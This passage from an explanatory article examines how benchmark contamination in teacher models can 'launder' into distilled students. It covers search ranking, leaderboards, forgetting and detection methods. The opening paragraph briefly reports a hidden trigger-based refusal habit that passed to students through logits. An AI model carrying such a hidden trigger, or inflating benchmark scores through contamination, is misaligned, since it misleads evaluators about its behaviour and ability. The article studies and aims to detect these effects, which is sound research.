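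Students built on the teacher's own model gained an average of 3.6 points on GPQA, and the smaller students gained 3.8. Subliminal learning usually works best between models with the same starting weights, so these results don't suggest that it caused the gains, but they are too noisy to rule it out. In a separate experiment, a hidden habit of refusing requests that contained a trigger passed to students through logits but hardly at all through text.

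### Search ranking

Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney (2024) tested contaminated teachers in web search a month before the first paper on data laundering appeared. Their paper, *Training on the Test Model*, studied models that rank documents by how well they answer a query. Test data made up less than 0.1% of their teacher's training examples, which is much closer to accidental contamination than a teacher trained only on the test.

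One of their methods was RankNet, which trains the student to put pairs of documents in the same order as the teacher. If the teacher ranks document i above document j, and the student gives them scores of sᵢ and sⱼ, the penalty is

log(1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

The penalty is about 0.69 when the student gives both documents the same score and 0.13 when it puts i ahead by 2 points.

With RankNet, the student's score on TREC COVID, a set of searches about the coronavirus, rose from 0.604 to 0.718. The measure, nDCG@10, adds up credit for relevant documents in the first ten results, with more credit for those near the top. A relevant document in third place counts half as much as one in first. The total is divided by the best possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

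On the same searches, however, the student's mean average precision, which also counts relevant documents further down the list, fell from 0.163 to 0.091. A student that had absorbed the test's relevance judgements would normally improve on both measures. On another collection, TREC Deep Learning 2020, contamination lowered the score. A very small amount of test data in a teacher's training can coincide with a large gain on one measure, but these results don't show a general improvement on the test.

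Developers rarely know whether their teacher is contaminated. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a small model trained on physics problems written by a leading AI model, and raises the possibility that the leading model leaked solutions from its own training data. The small model gained 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of problems adapted from public sources, and 5.7 points on a private benchmark. A substantial leak should have produced larger gains on the public problems than on the private ones.

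### What could explain the disagreement

The four main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What the contaminated teacher saw | Student's ability beforehand | Transfer set | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansurov and colleagues | The test questions and answers, until it scored 93% to 100% | Chance level for BERT and GPT-2 | Medical or reading exam questions | Up to about 48 points on GPQA, compared with the same student without a teacher |
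| Luo and colleagues | The training set, with some examples swapped for the test set | General language ability | The benchmark's clean training set | Always smaller than from direct contamination, and significant on two of eight benchmarks |
| *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* | GPQA's main set, including all the test questions | General language ability, but near chance on GPQA | Dolly answers or number sequences | 1.0 to 1.5 points with number sequences and 4.0 to 5.1 with Dolly, compared with a clean teacher |
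| Kalal and colleagues | Search data, with less than 0.1% from the test | A language model with general training | Search results scored by the teacher | 0.114 on one measure, with losses elsewhere |

Of these differences, the gap between training and test data has the best experimental support, because Luo and colleagues varied it deliberately. But it cannot be the whole explanation, since Dolly answers and number sequences are also very different from GPQA questions, yet the Qwen and Gemma students gained only a few points.

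Those students also show that a low starting score isn't enough to produce a large laundering gain, since they began near chance on GPQA, as BERT did. But they and their teachers had much broader knowledge than BERT, so most of what a teacher wrote about an ordinary question probably reflected that knowledge and not its training on the test. Luo and colleagues tried teachers with broader knowledge, replacing BERT with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the laundering gains stayed small. The gains had mostly been small with BERT as the teacher too, so this result doesn't show whether broader knowledge would shrink a large gain like the one on GPQA.

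The amount of training may matter too. The Qwen and Gemma students had 3,000 transfer examples, compared with 20,000 for BERT. BERT reached 49% on GPQA with only 500, so a small transfer set doesn't always prevent leakage, but learning from text alone can take far more data. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a student trained on a teacher's number sequences needed about 3.4 million examples to pick up a hidden habit of answering in French. Which layers are trained can also change the result. In the same paper, a letter-counting student scored 44% when training could adjust all the main types of layer in both models, and 60% when it could adjust only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text.

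Another possible cause is the kind of output that the student imitates. BERT learned to match its teacher's scores for the answer options, and it used its own option scores to choose answers on GPQA. This may be why even random characters worked as a transfer set. The Qwen and Gemma students matched their teachers' choices of words and numbers, in transfer sets without multiple-choice questions. With Dolly, they gained no more from logits than from text, but these were logits for the next word in ordinary prose. A direct test would be to have a contaminated Qwen teacher score the options of medical exam questions and train a Qwen student on those scores. If this student gained far more than the one trained on Dolly, the form of the output would explain much of the disagreement.

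## What the finding means for leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. Developers sometimes publish a few lines about a model's training data, but if the model learned from a teacher, the people who run the leaderboard rarely know what the teacher trained on.

Running the benchmark independently doesn't solve this problem, because a laundered student gets the same inflated score no matter who runs the test. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that AI companies report with scores from its own runs, and for the top models it tested, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This suggests companies aren't greatly exaggerating their scores, but it doesn't rule out laundering.

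GPQA Diamond no longer separates the leading models. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the two highest scores, 96.3% and 96.1% at different settings, followed by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. One percentage point is two questions, and the standard error at these scores is about 1.4 points.

GPQA Diamond still separates smaller models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores from 43.4% for the smallest version to 84.3% for the largest. Developers often make small models by distillation, so laundering could matter most where the benchmark is still useful.

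### Distillation in released models

Gemma is Google's family of models with downloadable weights. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the Gemma 3 models as "trained with distillation". Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4's training as similar, but the sections on training don't name a teacher. They mention contamination only to say that Google filters the pre-training data "to decontaminate benchmarks", and they don't explain how the filter works or whether Google also used it on a teacher's data.

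The Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation differently for its V4 models. It trained separate expert models for different domains, then combined their abilities in a single model through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teachers' judgements of them. DeepSeek describes the initial training data only as more than 32 trillion "diverse and high-quality tokens". NVIDIA's documentation for the smaller V4-Flash lists the data collection and labelling methods as "Undisclosed".

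Some distilled models combine the work of several companies. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* notes that DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of its R1 model. To rule out contamination in one of these Qwen models, an outsider would need Alibaba's data for the original Qwen model as well as DeepSeek's data for R1.

No leaderboard score appears to have been traced to laundering. Mansurov and colleagues warn that laundering could happen by accident, but they don't name a released model in which it did. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that laundering is rare, because outsiders would find it hard to prove without the teacher's training data.

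### How much test knowledge a real teacher holds

The teachers in the original experiments trained on the test until they answered nearly every question correctly. A commercial model's training data is more likely to contain test questions a few times among trillions of words, and the model may forget them.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured this forgetting in models with up to 1.6 billion weights. They put test examples into the training data up to 144 times and varied the total amount of data. When models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, even minor contamination raised benchmark scores. With more than five times that much data, models could forget examples they had seen 144 times.

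Many current models train on far more than five times the Chinchilla amount. The 27-billion-weight Gemma 3, for example, trained on 14 trillion tokens, about 26 times the Chinchilla amount. Bordt and colleagues estimate that by the end of training, Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, had forgotten the data from the beginning.

However, their largest training set was 40 billion tokens, which is five times the Chinchilla amount for a model with 400 million weights. The experiments that trained models from scratch could therefore show this forgetting directly only in models with fewer than 400 million weights. Further training of OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, supported the result, but much larger models may still remember more.

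Forgetting also depends on when the model sees the test. A model trains on trillions of tokens after questions it sees at the start, but on almost none after questions it sees in the final stage. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of late exposure in Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. The data for its reinforcement learning, a late stage that rewards good answers, contained exact copies of 70% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the developers had reported Olmo 3's score.

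Spiesberger and colleagues mainly looked for soft contamination, their term for training examples that match a test question in content but not in wording. They searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its earlier training data, and used a language model to judge the closest matches. They found a match for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of harder programming problems.

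Many of these matches probably didn't come from a leak. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise that many programmers have solved independently. A model that learns to solve it from ordinary code has learned something useful, even if its score is weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores with MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form, because they had found no matches for it in Olmo 3's data. They trained one copy of the model on 10,000 clean examples and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by reworded versions of half of the MuSR problems. The second copy scored 16.9 points higher on that half and 11.4 points higher on the other half. Two Qwen models showed similar gains.

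This experiment may have used more contamination than most benchmarks have. Each of the 125 problems had four reworded versions among the 10,000 examples, a rate that Spiesberger and colleagues based on their findings for MBPP. Reworded versions of basic Python exercises like those in MBPP are probably much more common in training data than reworded versions of difficult science questions.

Even if a teacher gained 17 points in this way, its students might gain little. In the later GPQA experiments, students built on the same model as their teacher gained at most about a fifth as much as the teacher had. At that rate, the students would gain at most about 3 points, which is no more than the usual sampling error on GPQA Diamond. A student that learns from the teacher's scores for answer options, as BERT did, might gain more.

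### Searching the training data

Filters for text that overlaps with the test cannot detect a laundered student, because its transfer set contains no test questions. A search for similar meaning would also fail if the transfer set consisted of number sequences or random characters. These searches are useful only on the teacher's training data.

Benchmark makers can also plant a trace before they publish. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a way to reword questions so that the choice of words follows a hidden statistical pattern. In its experiments, the evidence of contamination became stronger as models trained directly on more copies of the reworded questions. A tester might find the same trace in a contaminated teacher, but a student that learns from other text may not pick it up.

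### Testing what the model remembers

Another common check is to give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can continue with the original wording. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) examined this check on seven models using MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of these problems exactly from the first 60% of the text. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training that model on R1's answers, completed only 2.6% exactly in Anand's test.

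Anand suggests that the distilled model may have lost the wording of the test questions but kept the benefit of contamination. In this case the student's starting weights were contaminated, not its teacher, and Anand calls the result "consistent with, not proof of, a false negative". The check should work even less well on a laundered student, which never saw the questions. The BERT teacher in the original experiments only scored answer options, so its student had no reason to learn the questions' wording.

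The check can also raise false alarms. When Anand supplied 80% of the text, the models exactly completed 6.2% of problems from a 2026 contest held after their release. Many contest problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess without having seen the problem.

*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector designed for distilled models. It gives the student a question and records the probability of each token in the student's answer. A student tends to assign higher probabilities when the question was in its transfer set, so the detector measures how far each probability falls below a reference value. If the reference value is 0.9, probabilities of 0.99, 0.7 and 0.5 fall short by 0, 0.2 and 0.4. In its simplest form, the score is the average of the nonzero shortfalls, here 0.3, and a low score suggests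 that the student was trained on the question.

In one experiment, this detector caught 47% of the questions in a student's transfer set while wrongly flagging 1% of other questions. But it would not detect laundering, because a laundered student's transfer set contains no test questions.

Detectors can fail even when the model has trained directly on the test. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports results for contaminated models that then went through reinforcement learning. On GPQA, a check for memorised wording distinguished questions the model had trained on from other questions only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that compared the model with a reference model reached about 86%, but it is unclear whether it would work on a student whose training included none of the questions.

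A tester could instead try to identify the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) presents a way to pick the most likely teacher from a list of candidates, using the student's original model for comparison. Its test cases include six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. If the tester can identify the teacher, they know which model's training data to ask about, though they still don't know what that data contains.

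### Newly written questions

The most promising check for outsiders is to test the model on new questions of equal difficulty, which requires no access to training data. A student that had only absorbed the test answers, as the two-layer BERT probably had, would score only as well as it did before distillation.

Small laundering gains are much harder to detect. If a model scores 60% on GPQA Diamond and 55% on the new questions, the difference could easily be luck, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and the standard error of the first score is about 3.5 points. Writing more new questions would not reduce that error.

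The new questions may also be harder than the old ones. Testers can partly correct for this by giving both sets to several models. Harder questions should lower every model's score, but a laundered student's score should fall further than the others.

Soft contamination creates another difficulty, because it raised Olmo 3's score even on the half of MuSR that the model had not trained on. It would probably also raise scores on new questions in the same style, so testing on them would not reveal the inflation. Olmo 3's score on TrueDetective, a separate benchmark of detective stories, stayed about the same. A separately made benchmark on the same subject may therefore reveal the inflation, although its difficulty is harder to match to the original's.

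### Known teachers and private tests

Mansurov and colleagues propose a different remedy for each kind of laundering. To avoid laundering by accident, developers can choose teachers with known training data, such as the models from LLM360, which publishes its models' training data. Outsiders can then check the data, but publishing it doesn't guarantee that the teacher is clean. Olmo 3's developers tried to remove benchmark questions, but the ZebraLogic copies were still in the published data.

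Spiesberger and colleagues point out that they could find this contamination only because Olmo 3's developers were unusually open about their data. They warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than other models, since that would give developers a reason to hide their data. The remedy limits developers to the few teachers whose data is public.

Mansurov and colleagues propose private benchmarks to counter deliberate laundering. Developers would submit their models' answers to a leaderboard, which would calculate the scores without revealing the correct answers. This would make it harder to train a teacher on the test, but a developer who can see the questions could still have experts or a stronger model answer them and train the teacher on those answers.

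Keeping the questions secret as well gives better protection. Artificial Analysis uses several private tests, including AA-Briefcase for office work and FrontierCode for programming. But if a company runs its model only on its own servers, testers have to send the company the questions, so secrecy depends on the company not keeping them for training.

Mansurov and colleagues acknowledge that private tests make it harder to study a model's mistakes and improve the benchmark. MMLU-Redux was able to identify the errors in MMLU because MMLU's questions and answers are public. Similar errors in a private test could lower the scores of models that answer correctly, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

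Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, compromises by publishing 2,500 questions and keeping a separate private set to check whether models do unusually well on the public ones. Outsiders can look for errors in the public questions, but only the benchmark's makers can correct the private set.
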